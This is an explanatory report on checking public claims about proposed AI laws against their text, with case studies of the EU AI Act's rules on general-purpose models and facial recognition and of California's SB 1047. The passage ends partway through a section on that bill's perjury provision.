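# How Accurately Public Debate Described the Text of Proposed AI Laws

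## How to check a claim about a bill against its text

A bill is a draft law that has no force until a legislature passes it, and its wording can change many times before then. Legislators in the European Union, California and the US Congress have proposed laws on artificial intelligence in recent years, and most people know these proposals only from what companies, campaigners, politicians and journalists tell them. Those accounts can differ widely. People described SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, as everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", according to *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute.

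Anyone can check a claim about what a bill would require by reading its text, though this will not settle disagreements about values. Checking is difficult because a bill's most quotable sentences often have no legal force, and the text a reader finds online may not be the version that the person making the claim had in mind.

### The parts of a bill

A bill's operative text consists of the clauses that would bind somebody if the bill passed. A bill also has a title, headings and often a set of findings, which describe the problem the legislature wants to solve. Findings can be dramatic, and campaigners like to quote them. But Killion (2022) explains in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a guide for the US Congressional Research Service, that findings generally have no independent legal effect and cannot override a clear clause. Courts turn to them mainly when a clause is ambiguous or when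 someone challenges the law's constitutionality. European Union laws open with numbered recitals, which serve a similar purpose. Under the EU's drafting rules, set out in its *Joint Practical Guide*, recitals give reasons and may not contain binding provisions.

The central clause in the operative text is usually a duty. "Shall" requires an action, "may" permits it, and "may not" prohibits it. In many AI bills the main duty is to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, which means doing what a sensible party would do in the circumstances. A developer that took sensible precautions has met the standard even if its model later causes harm.

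Who the duty applies to depends on other clauses, often pages away. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) gives the usual order for a federal bill: the main rule, then exceptions, then special rules, with definitions near the end. Someone who stops after the main rule will miss its limits. Killion's first piece of advice is to scan the whole bill before studying any one section.

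A definition can narrow a duty that looks broad when read alone. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law of 2010, forbids employers to retaliate against whistleblowers, including for disclosures that another statute requires or protects. An employee who had reported suspected securities violations to senior management sued under it, and the lower court thought the law covered internal reports. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2018 because the same section defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the employee had not done. Quoting only the retaliation clause would therefore have been accurate but misleading about whom the law protected. The wording of a definition also matters, since one that uses "means" is a complete list, while one that uses "includes" leaves room for more. If a bill amends an older statute, the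 relevant definition may be in that statute instead of the bill.

The most important definition in an AI bill is usually that of the covered model, the kind of AI model to which the duties apply. Drafters often define it with a compute threshold, a cut-off for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The version of SB 1047 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered in June 2024 covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

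Exceptions remove cases that the main rule would otherwise catch, and some exceptions have exceptions of their own. The penalty also matters, because a requirement without one may change very little. In 2017, for example, Congress voted to set the penalty for going without required health insurance at $0. It was still correct to say that the wording of the law required people to buy insurance, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that two people could not challenge the requirement in court because it no longer exposed them to any sanction.

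Many bills also contain a rule of construction, a clause on how courts should read the rest of the bill, often listing what the bill does not change. These clauses are weaker than they look, especially against preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Even a bill with a clause protecting state law may override some of it. Congress can preempt state law expressly, and a clause displacing state laws "related to" a subject reaches further than one displacing laws only where a federal rule is "covering" it. Courts can also infer preemption from a conflict between the two laws. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal car-safety statute preserved liability under common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. The Supreme Court still blocked a state-law claim over a missing airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several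 kinds of restraint.

### Versions and summaries

A bill in Congress can exist in several versions: as introduced, as reported by a committee, as engrossed (passed by one house) and as enrolled (passed by both in identical words). GovInfo's *Congressional Bills*, the official guide to these labels, also describes the "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which strikes out everything after the opening formula and inserts new text. The bill keeps its number, so two people can honestly cite the same number while talking about different proposals.

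California prints the date of every amendment at the top of the bill. Amendments can change a bill's subject. The UC Merced Library gives the example of a 2011 bill in which, by its fourth version, provisions on public contracts had replaced unrelated material. Italics mark additions and strikeout marks deletions. In an amended bill, they show changes from the previous version and not from existing law, as the California Globe's *What is being amended when a bill gets amended multiple times* points out, so a struck-out sentence may never have been law.

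The EU procedure is different because several complete texts exist side by side. The European Commission makes a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle a position on it. Negotiators from all three institutions then meet in what are called trilogues. They work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise, which they keep revising. The result is a provisional agreement that Parliament and Council must still approve. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counted 973 such meetings in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks, so outsiders may be arguing for weeks at a time about a compromise text they cannot see. During that period, a claim such as "the AI Act would ban this" can hardly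 be checked unless the speaker says which column it refers to.

Official summaries are useful, but they may not match a bill's current text. The Congressional Research Service writes an abstract of about 250 words when a federal bill is introduced and a new digest after each major action, according to the Library of Congress. Each summary therefore describes one version of the bill. LegiSource's *How to Keep Up With a Changing Bill* warns that in Colorado the summary printed on a bill stays the same even after the legislature amends the text below it. A summary can also be ahead of the printed text, as when the California committee's analysis of SB 1047 summarised the bill "as proposed to be amended". Official documents can also contain opinions, such as that analysis's statement that the bill's requirements "are not onerous".

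A sponsor's press release is even further from the text. The sponsor wants the bill to pass, legislators don't vote on the release, and nobody has to correct it after the bill is amended. Killion notes that if a dispute over the law reached court, explanations in summaries, committee reports and other unenacted statements might not persuade the judge.

### An invented bill and four kinds of statement

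Suppose a legislator introduces this bill:

1. "Covered model" means an AI model whose training used computing power costing more than $100 million.
2. A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent its covered model from causing mass casualties.
3. Section 2 does not apply to harm from a copy of the model that another person has altered.

A supporter who mentions the $100 million threshold is describing the bill's wording, which anyone can check in a few seconds. A lawyer who argues that releasing a model without testing it would break section 2 is making a legal inference. Section 2 does not mention testing, so the conclusion depends on what courts have expected of careful people in comparable trades. "AI companies will leave the state if this passes" is a forecast, and "This is a sensible compromise" is a value judgement.

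Fact-checkers draw similar lines. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), a scheme for sorting claims developed with the British charity Full Fact, has separate categories for current laws and predictions. The American site PolitiFact does not rate opinions (Adair, 2013, *Principles of PolitiFact*). In real speech, these kinds of claim are mixed together. "This reckless bill would make developers guarantee that their models are safe, and it will drive them abroad" contains a value judgement, a claim about the wording and a forecast. PolitiFact examines the pieces of such a sentence and then gives the whole sentence one rating. With bills it is better to rate each piece separately, because developers might move abroad over a bill that requires no guarantee.

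### The four grades

A claim is *accurate* if the version of the bill that was current when the speaker made the claim supports it, with definitions and exceptions taken into account. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a software system for public debate about AI rules, gives a good short list of what must match: numbers, dates, jurisdiction, legal force and exceptions. A claim is *true of another version* if it fits a version that was already public but not current. It is a *disputed reading* if the wording reasonably supports both the claim and its denial. It is *false* if no public version supports it on any reasonable reading.

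A claim can quote a bill accurately and still be false because it leaves out an exception. This happens when the exception removes the duty in the case the speaker is complaining about. Leaving out an exception for some other case does not make the claim false.

PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", measure how far a statement is from the truth. The four grades record why a statement is inaccurate, which is more useful when a bill's text keeps changing. Both methods judge a claim as of the date someone made it.

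Any of the four grades can apply to a statement about the wording. A legal inference can be graded accurate or false only where a definition, an explicit clause or settled case law leaves only one answer. Otherwise it is a disputed reading. Forecasts and value judgements get no grade, but any claims about the wording made to support them do.

Four speakers each make a claim about the invented bill. Supporters of the bill make the first and third claims, and opponents make the second and fourth. The legislature then amends section 1 so that a covered model "means an AI model trained using more than 10^26 operations", with no mention of cost. All four speakers repeat their claims after the amendment.

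| Claim | Original bill | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A company that spends $10 million training a model from scratch would have no duties. | Accurate | True of another version |
| Developers would have to guarantee that their models never cause a disaster. | False | False |
| A developer would have no duty over a copy that a stranger had connected to new software tools. | Disputed reading | Disputed reading |
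| The bill could cover a cheap model if its training used enough computation. | False | Accurate |

To check the $10 million claim, suppose that 10^18 operations cost $1 on the day of the amendment. Then 10^26 operations cost $100 million, and the old and new thresholds cover the same models. A budget of $10 million buys 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit, so the bill still does not cover the company. But that now depends on the price of computing. If the price falls to a twentieth, the same $10 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations and the bill covers the company. The amendment therefore removed the supporter's promise from the text. According to Brookings, SB 1047 changed in the other direction, from a compute threshold alone to one with a cost test, so that cheaper computing would not bring in smaller firms.

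Without the phrase "from scratch," the claim would also cover a company that spends $10 million adapting a model that someone else trained for $200 million. Section 1 does not settle whose spending counts, so the claim's grade would drop to a disputed reading.

The claim about a guarantee is wrong for two reasons. Reasonable care never means certainty, and the amendment did not change section 2. The claim about software tools remains unresolved because the bill does not define "altered". Connecting a model to a web browser changes what the model can do but not its trained parameters. Drafters can resolve this kind of ambiguity with a definition. For example, the June 2024 text of SB 1047 defined "post-training modification" to include giving a model access to tools or data.

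In the last row, an opponent repeated the same claim, which was wrong at first but became correct once a later version of the bill included the rule. The first grade stands because no version contained the rule when the opponent first spoke.

### Where the method runs out

A false claim about the text can express a reasonable fear. Wording may be vague. The list of critical harms in the June 2024 version of SB 1047, for example, ended with other grave harms "of comparable severity", so nobody could have listed in advance every harm it covered. A bill may also leave decisions to officials. In the same version, a new state agency was to set the compute threshold from 2027, though it could not change the $100 million figure. A critic would have been wrong to say that the bill covered models below 10^26 operations, but right to warn that officials could later lower that number. Any legislature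 can also amend its own law later, but a fear that it will do so is a forecast about politics, and the current text is weak evidence either way.

It is also uncertain how a court will interpret a clause. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court had to interpret a health-insurance law that referred to an exchange "established by the State". The majority considered the law as a whole and read those words to include exchanges that the federal government had set up. The dissenters thought the plain words ruled that out. A careful fact-checker working from the clause alone could easily have agreed with the dissenters.

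Published comparisons of AI bills with their critics' claims also need checking, because many come from people who had already taken a side. The California committee promised "to set the record straight" on SB 1047 in an analysis that also praised the bill as a strong framework. The Brookings commentary, published two days before the governor's veto, examined four groups of misrepresentations, all by opponents, and tested no supporter's claims. It may well have been right about all four, and it conceded that one was ambiguous. Readers can check those findings against the clauses it cites, but they need other sources to find supporters' errors.

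## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. It sorts most AI systems by their use. Article 5 prohibits a short list of practices. Systems in sensitive fields such as hiring count as "high-risk", and companies may sell them only after meeting detailed requirements. Language models fitted this scheme badly because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Much of the public argument in 2023 was about how to treat them.

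### Three texts on general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. A developer would have had duties only if the finished system had a high-risk purpose under Article 6 or fell under Article 52, which required chatbot providers to tell users they were dealing with a machine. The Council's position of December 2022 added Articles 4a to 4c, which would have applied many of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might later be used for a high-risk purpose.

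The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the position it adopted on 14 June, created duties for every provider of a "foundation model", a model trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many tasks. Under Article 28b, a provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of its datasets, test the model, write documentation for companies building on it, set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Providers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

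The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation 2024/1689, sets two tiers of obligations for general-purpose models. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this upper tier if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can change that threshold. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act to postpone the high-risk obligations.

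| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Regulation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | None of their own | Article 28b, for all foundation models | Article 53 for all, Article 55 for systemic risk |
| Compute threshold | None | None | 10^25 operations, Article 51(2) |
| Open source | No exemption | Article 2(5e) exempts components but not foundation models | Article 53(2) lifts two of the four basic duties, unless the model has systemic risk |
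| Live facial recognition by police in public | Prohibited with exceptions, Article 5(1)(d) | Prohibited without exceptions, Article 5(1)(d) | Prohibited with exceptions, Article 5(1)(h) |

### The claim that the Act targeted American open-source software

On 11 May 2023 two parliamentary committees approved the text that the full Parliament adopted in June with few changes. By 13 May people were sharing *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023), a blog post by Delos Prime on the site Technomancers.ai. Prime wrote that the amended Act "would ban American companies" such as OpenAI, Google and IBM from offering API access to generative models, which lets other people's software use the models over the internet.

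This was false, because Article 28b(1) listed "as a service" among the ways of supplying a foundation model and attached the same duties to all of them. Some companies might have failed to meet those duties, but they had a way to comply. The text also did not single out Americans. Recital 10 called for the rules to apply without discrimination to providers inside and outside the EU, and two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were among the Act's critics. Prime was right that the law would reach foreign companies whose systems produced output meant for use in the EU.

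The post also claimed that models would need "extensive, and expensive, licensing". Article 28b required registration and documentation, but no authority had to approve a foundation model before its release. Prime put the fines at €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, which matched the band for high-risk systems with faulty data governance or transparency. Breaches of the foundation-model duties fell into a lower band of €10 million or 2%. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) gives a higher maximum of €40 million or 7% for prohibited practices.

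Confusion between the two sets of rules would also explain the claim that GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, would be liable as an "importer" of unlicensed models. The importer's duties in Article 26 concerned high-risk AI systems. Baldur Bjarnason, who answered the post on his site Software Crisis, also pointed out that Article 2(5) did not change the existing liability rules for hosting companies. He compared those rules to Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what users post. The European protection is weaker, because a host can lose it by leaving material online after learning that it is illegal, but Bjarnason was right that the Act did not remove it.

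One accurate claim in the post was that open-source foundation models were not exempt from the Act. Article 2(5e) exempted "AI components" under open-source licences but did not extend that exemption to foundation models. Article 28b(1) also applied its duties to models "provided under free and open source licences".

Defenders of the Act also made mistakes about it. In its official summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament reported that members had "added exemptions" for open-source components, but did not mention that foundation models were excluded from these exemptions. The statement was correct for someone publishing a small software tool, but it would have misled someone about to publish a language model into thinking the exemptions applied.

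Bjarnason's reassurance about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a special purpose, was also too broad. Another copy of Prime's post, *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023), has the heading "LoRA Essentially Banned", referring to a popular fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute. Bjarnason rightly rejected the idea of a ban, but he told developers who fine-tuned a compliant model that they would "probably be fine". Article 28b(4), however, extended the extra duties for generative AI to "providers who specialise a foundation model into a generative AI system", which could have included a developer who turned a general model into a chatbot.

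### The open-source critics' best case

Open-source developers had a much stronger argument than the one in the blog post. The policy group Open Future made it in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), published on the day of the committee vote. Article 28b covered openly licensed models, but its duties applied only to a provider that placed a model on the market or put it into service. Under recital 12b, neither developing open-source components together nor putting them in public repositories should count as placing them on the market. Open Future concluded that the text was ambiguous about whether a volunteer who uploaded a model had to comply.

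Stability AI, which published open image-generating models, read the text more strictly. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, it argued that the reassurance appeared only in the recitals, while the binding articles denied models the exemption and defined "putting into service" to include any supply of a model to a deployer. This argument has force, because recitals are not binding. But Article 28b(1) established only that an open licence did not exempt a model, not whether uploading one for free was a market activity, and the Act's definition of making a product available on the market required "a commercial activity". The claim that volunteers would be covered was therefore a reasonable but disputed reading.

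On 26 July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), Creative Commons, Open Future and two open research groups sent EU policymakers a joint paper, published as EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. It is a good example of how to object to a bill, since nearly every complaint cites a paragraph number. The signatories called the quality management system in Article 28b(2)(f) the biggest obstacle because it presupposes a finished product and staff with legal knowledge, which volunteer projects lack. Article 28b(3) required providers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as an informal group with no legal entity to keep it. Article 28b(2)(d) covered energy use, which only the owner of the computers can measure accurately.

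They also counted several hundred models that met the definition of a foundation model, among the more than 250,000 hosted on Hugging Face. Article 28b therefore did not cover the large majority of open models, but it did reach well beyond a handful of giant companies. The definition had no cost threshold, and *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high risk foundation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the duties applied regardless of what a model could do.

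The coalition asked for only a partial exemption. It accepted risk assessment, data governance, documentation and the extra duties for generative AI as a baseline for all foundation models on the market or in service, but wanted the remaining duties to apply only above some threshold. GitHub, which the importer rule would supposedly have harmed, did not repeat Prime's claim and signed a paper that called recital 12b "helpful".

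A weaker objection was the coalition's warning that Article 28b(2)(a) "could be interpreted" to require outside auditors. The clause mentioned independent experts only as an example, after the words "such as", so this was at best a disputed reading. Press coverage then dropped the qualification. Morrison's *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?* (2023), on the news site Tech Monitor, stated under its headline that the legislation "mandated" third-party auditing.

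Replies to the critics were mostly about whether open models deserved special treatment. An expert whom Morrison interviewed thought open source was incompatible with safe deployment because nobody can easily take responsibility for misuse. A contributor to the legal site Verfassungsblog (December 2023) made a similar point about powerful open models, and forecast that compliance would cost roughly 1% of total development costs for models below the level of GPT-4 and Gemini. A cost that low would do little to help a volunteer group, whose difficulty was less the money than having nobody to keep the records.

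### Whether ChatGPT would be "high-risk"

On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. According to press reports, he was worried that the law would class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI might leave the EU was a conditional forecast, so this report does not grade it. His underlying worry, that the Act would classify OpenAI's models as high-risk, did not match the committee text, which was then thirteen days old. High-risk status depended on use, with the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 and those for foundation models in Articles 28 to 28b. A recital stated that the new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI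 systems". The high-risk rules could still have affected OpenAI. If an employer had used GPT-4 to screen job applicants, the screening system would have been high-risk, and Article 28(2) would have required OpenAI to supply information and technical help.

The Council's text of December 2022 came closer to what Altman feared. It would have applied high-risk requirements to a general-purpose system based on how someone might use it, so the claim that ChatGPT would face those requirements was true of that text. The stronger claim, that all such systems would be high-risk, was false of the Commission's, the Council's and Parliament's texts.

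In June 2023 Billy Perrigo of *Time* magazine published papers that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in 2022. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, while conceding that people could use the model in high-risk ways. It asked legislators to drop a draft amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work, and to rely on the disclosure duty in Article 52 instead. It also wanted to be able to update its models for safety reasons without first undergoing a lengthy official assessment. The amendment does not appear in Parliament's June 2023 text. OpenAI's private papers were more exact than Altman's public remarks because they addressed particular draft clauses while legislators were still considering them.

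More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, published an open letter against Parliament's text on 30 June 2023. Their main claim about the wording, which differed from Altman's, was that foundation models, "regardless of their use cases, would be heavily regulated". "Heavily" is a judgement, but the rest was accurate, since Article 28b applied to a model whatever its customers did with it. Their warning that the law would damage Europe's competitiveness was a forecast.

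Dragoș Tudorache, who had led Parliament's work on the text with Brando Benifei, answered that the signatories could not have read it carefully. He said the draft contained a light regime that required transparency and "nothing else". That was false, and in this exchange the executives had described Article 28b more accurately than he did. Parliament's version also required risk mitigation, data governance, a quality management system and safeguards against illegal output.

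Some of the legal press also confused the Act's risk categories. Lexology's *AI Act adopted by Parliament* (2023) announced the foundations of "an EU ban on a range of 'high-risk' AI". The Act allows companies to sell high-risk systems that meet its requirements, and Article 5 bans a separate set of practices.

### Scoring the developers against the draft

The day after Parliament's vote, four researchers at Stanford University examined how far existing models already met the text (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*). They extracted 22 requirements for foundation-model providers and kept the 12 that they could check from public information. They wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement and applied it to ten providers, for a maximum score of 48. The two lead authors scored every provider separately, with a Cohen's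 kappa of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). All four authors then settled the differences in discussion.

BLOOM, an open model by Hugging Face and the BigScience research project, scored highest, with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 25 and Meta's LLaMA scored 21 (Tech Brew, 2023). Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha each scored below a quarter of the maximum. Most providers did badly on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation.

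Open developers scored well on describing their data and computing resources, where EleutherAI received 19 of 20 points. Closed developers did better on deployment, where PaLM 2 received 11 of 12, because a company that runs its own model can see and control how people use it. These scores undercut the idea that the draft was biased against open models as such. However, the study did not test the coalition's main complaints, because its 12 requirements included neither the quality management system nor the ten-year record.

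Bommasani and colleagues also argued that compliance was feasible. Taking the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42 out of 48, or 87.5%, so at least one of the two was already doing nearly enough on most requirements. But this total combines an open model with a closed one, and the researchers found that openness makes deployment harder to control. They acknowledged that the omitted requirements included some of the most substantive ones, so the scores understate the difficulty of complying with the whole article. They also wrote that their reading was "not genuine statutory interpretation". The draft gave no scale or pass mark, so the researchers set both using their own judgement of what good disclosure looks like.

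Journalists were less careful, although Axios' headline, *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), kept the word "draft". Tech Brew reported that most flagship models "don't currently comply with EU regulations", but no such regulation existed yet, and the text was the position of one of three institutions. Still, the study was unusual in that summer's debate because anyone who disliked a score could look up the requirement, the scale and the reason for the grade. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) records that members of the research centre then worked extensively with EU legislators during the negotiations.

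### The "ban" on live facial recognition

Live facial recognition, which the Act calls "real-time" remote biometric identification, compares the faces of passers-by with a database while a camera films them. Whether it is accurate to say that the EU "bans" it depends on when the claim was made.

The Commission's Article 5(1)(d) prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except to search for crime victims and missing children, prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and pursue people suspected of certain serious crimes. It was therefore false to say in 2021 that the proposal banned the technology. In June 2023, Parliament removed the exceptions and the words that limited the prohibition to law enforcement. Its official summary and Pingen (2023), in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, accurately described Parliament's position when they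 listed the use of these systems in public areas among the prohibited practices without qualification. Anyone who presented that position as the coming law left out the Council, whose governments wanted the exceptions.

The December 2023 deal restored the exceptions to the ban on police use of live biometric identification. Article 5(1)(h) of the final Regulation allows police to use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find suspects in crimes listed in Annex II that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing such use, and police need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in urgent cases they may begin and request approval within 24 hours. The prohibition covers only law enforcement,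 so a shop that scans its customers' faces is subject instead to data protection law and the rules for high-risk systems.

Since the December 2023 deal, the unqualified claim that the EU has banned live facial recognition has been true only of Parliament's earlier version of the Act. A European Commission web page has helped to sustain the claim. It lists real-time identification by police as one of eight prohibited practices and does not mention the exceptions in that list, although the Commission's announcement of the deal had referred to "narrow exceptions". Amnesty International made the opposite error when it accused the EU of deciding not to ban public mass surveillance. Article 5 does prohibit police from scanning a crowd with no listed purpose and no authorisation. Whether the exceptions are narrow enough is a value judgement, and it may be the more important question for the people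 being scanned.

### Which complaints changed the wording

The final rules for general-purpose models follow the open-source coalition's requests fairly closely. The coalition had asked for baseline duties and a threshold for further ones, and the Regulation provides these in Articles 53 and 55, with the threshold at 10^25 operations. The final text drops the general duties to run a quality management system and to register every model. Article 53(2) exempts open-weight models from the two documentation duties if their developers also publish information on architecture and use. Creative Commons' *On openness copyright EU AI Act final version appears to include promising* (2023), written days after the deal, described the treatment of open source as consistent with the organization's advocacy. Campaigners have an incentive to claim success, but the Regulation's text supports this claim.

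The exemption is partial. Developers of open models still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training content, and above the threshold they have all the duties of closed developers. During the last negotiations, Reuters saw a leaked compromise and reported that under it the Act "may exempt open-source models from strict regulation" (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo). People who dropped the "may" and spoke of a general exemption were wrong about the final text.

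The coalition was not the only influence, and perhaps not the main one. The idea of singling out the largest models predates the coalition's paper. The *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a draft of 14 April 2023, already defined "large training runs" as those above "a very high threshold" of computing resources. Parliament's June text had no such threshold. On 7 November the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed special duties for "high-impact" foundation models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). France, Germany and Italy pressed for self-regulation, apparently to protect their own start-ups, as Coulter and colleagues reported. Those three governments could have blocked a deal in the Council with the support of any one other.

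The changes to the Act match the accurate complaints. Critics said that open-source foundation models had no exemption and that the same duties applied to every provider regardless of size or use, and negotiators rewrote both points. OpenAI objected to a real draft amendment, and Parliament left it out. The false claims about an API ban, compulsory licences and importer liability for GitHub matched no clause in the draft, so negotiators had nothing to delete. These claims may have influenced politicians by adding to the general alarm, but negotiators edited the clauses that careful critics had cited by number. A similar open-source argument began in California before the Regulation had entered into force.

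## California's SB 1047: the main claims tested against each version

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 to guard against catastrophes involving the most powerful AI models. The bill's "critical harms" included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. Developers of covered models would have had to write a safety plan, test for dangerous capabilities and keep the ability to shut a model down. Both houses passed the bill in late August, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September.

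LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The bill began as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) and by April had become its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Six versions contain the changes that matter most to the public dispute. In all six, the attorney general would have enforced the duties in court. The table's last column shows which other state body would have had a role.

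| Version | Models covered | Safety standard | Certification and penalties | Shutdown | State body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 operations, or "similar performance" | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability to escape most duties; otherwise a plan giving "reasonable assurance" | Perjury for false exemption claims; fines up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | All copies in the control of "a person" | Frontier Model Division |
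| 16 April | Over 10^26 operations, or enough computing power for similar performance | Same test, now called the "limited duty exemption" | Perjury for annual certificates too | As in February | Frontier Model Division |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | "Reasonable assurance", for the exemption too | As in April | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster; exception for standard licences | Frontier Model Division |
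| 20 June | As on 5 June, plus covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | Reasonable assurance; no exemption | Perjury stays | "A covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | The Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models |
| 3 July | As on 20 June | As on 20 June | Perjury stays; fines become a share of computing cost | As on 20 June | As on 20 June |
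| 22 August (final) | As on 20 June, but the fine-tuning must cost over $10 million | "Reasonable care" | Signed statement without perjury; fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Government Operations Agency and a nine-member Board |

The "similar performance" test in the early versions helps explain much of the later argument. It could cover a model as capable as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if the covered model's training used less. Because training methods improve, a small company can often match last year's expensive model at a fraction of the price, so the test would have reached smaller developers over time. The California Legislature's 5 June version deleted the test and added the $100 million threshold.

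The limited duty exemption let a developer skip most of the bill's requirements if it could show, before training, that its model would not have a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and concluded that the bill prevented developers "from training frontier models altogether". That conclusion was false, because a developer without the exemption could still train its model by following the ordinary duties in section 22603(b). But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the timing was confusing and removed the exemption in June, so every covered developer faced the full set of duties. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the change for raising costs without improving safety.

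The fullest exchange about the text took place that summer. On 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) answered two prominent opponents: Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which then had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, replied point by point on 2 August. Wiener was writing about the 20 June version and Andreessen Horowitz about the 3 July version, but the coverage and shutdown clauses that Andreessen Horowitz quoted match the June wording. The law firm Orrick (2024) quoted the same main test, 10^26 operations and $100 million, on 19 July. Brookings reviewed the dispute in September, after the final amendments.

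### Proving that a model is safe

Critics often claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Opponents at Caltech called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that coders and entrepreneurs would have to "predict every possible use of their model".

The February text came closest to this. A developer seeking the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Developers without the exemption had to name tests in their safety plans that were strict enough to meet the same standard. That standard is demanding, although "reasonably" means it doesn't require proof.

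The 5 June version replaced the phrase with "reasonable assurance" and added that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". From 20 June, the plan had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The California Legislature's final version required "reasonable care to avoid producing" such a model.

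Wiener's letter did not directly address this claim. It described the main requirement as a safety evaluation before release, along with "other basic safety precautions". This understated the bill, since section 22603(c) of the June text also prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Andreessen Horowitz quoted the "full certainty" clause and objected that it explained only what reasonable assurance was not. The objection was fair, but in making it the firm conceded that the bill did not require certainty. Brookings counted the claim as a misrepresentation and noted that the disclaimer was already in the text when the Caltech letter appeared.

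The claim that developers had to prove a model could never cause harm was **false** of every version. No version set a standard of proof or certainty, and the duties concerned critical harms, not harm in general. Some of the bill's defenders made the same mistake. The Assembly committee, in the analysis where it promised to correct misconceptions, wrote that a model's original developer would be "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of the model after others had fine-tuned it up to a set amount.

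### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim was based on the requirement that a senior officer certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury.

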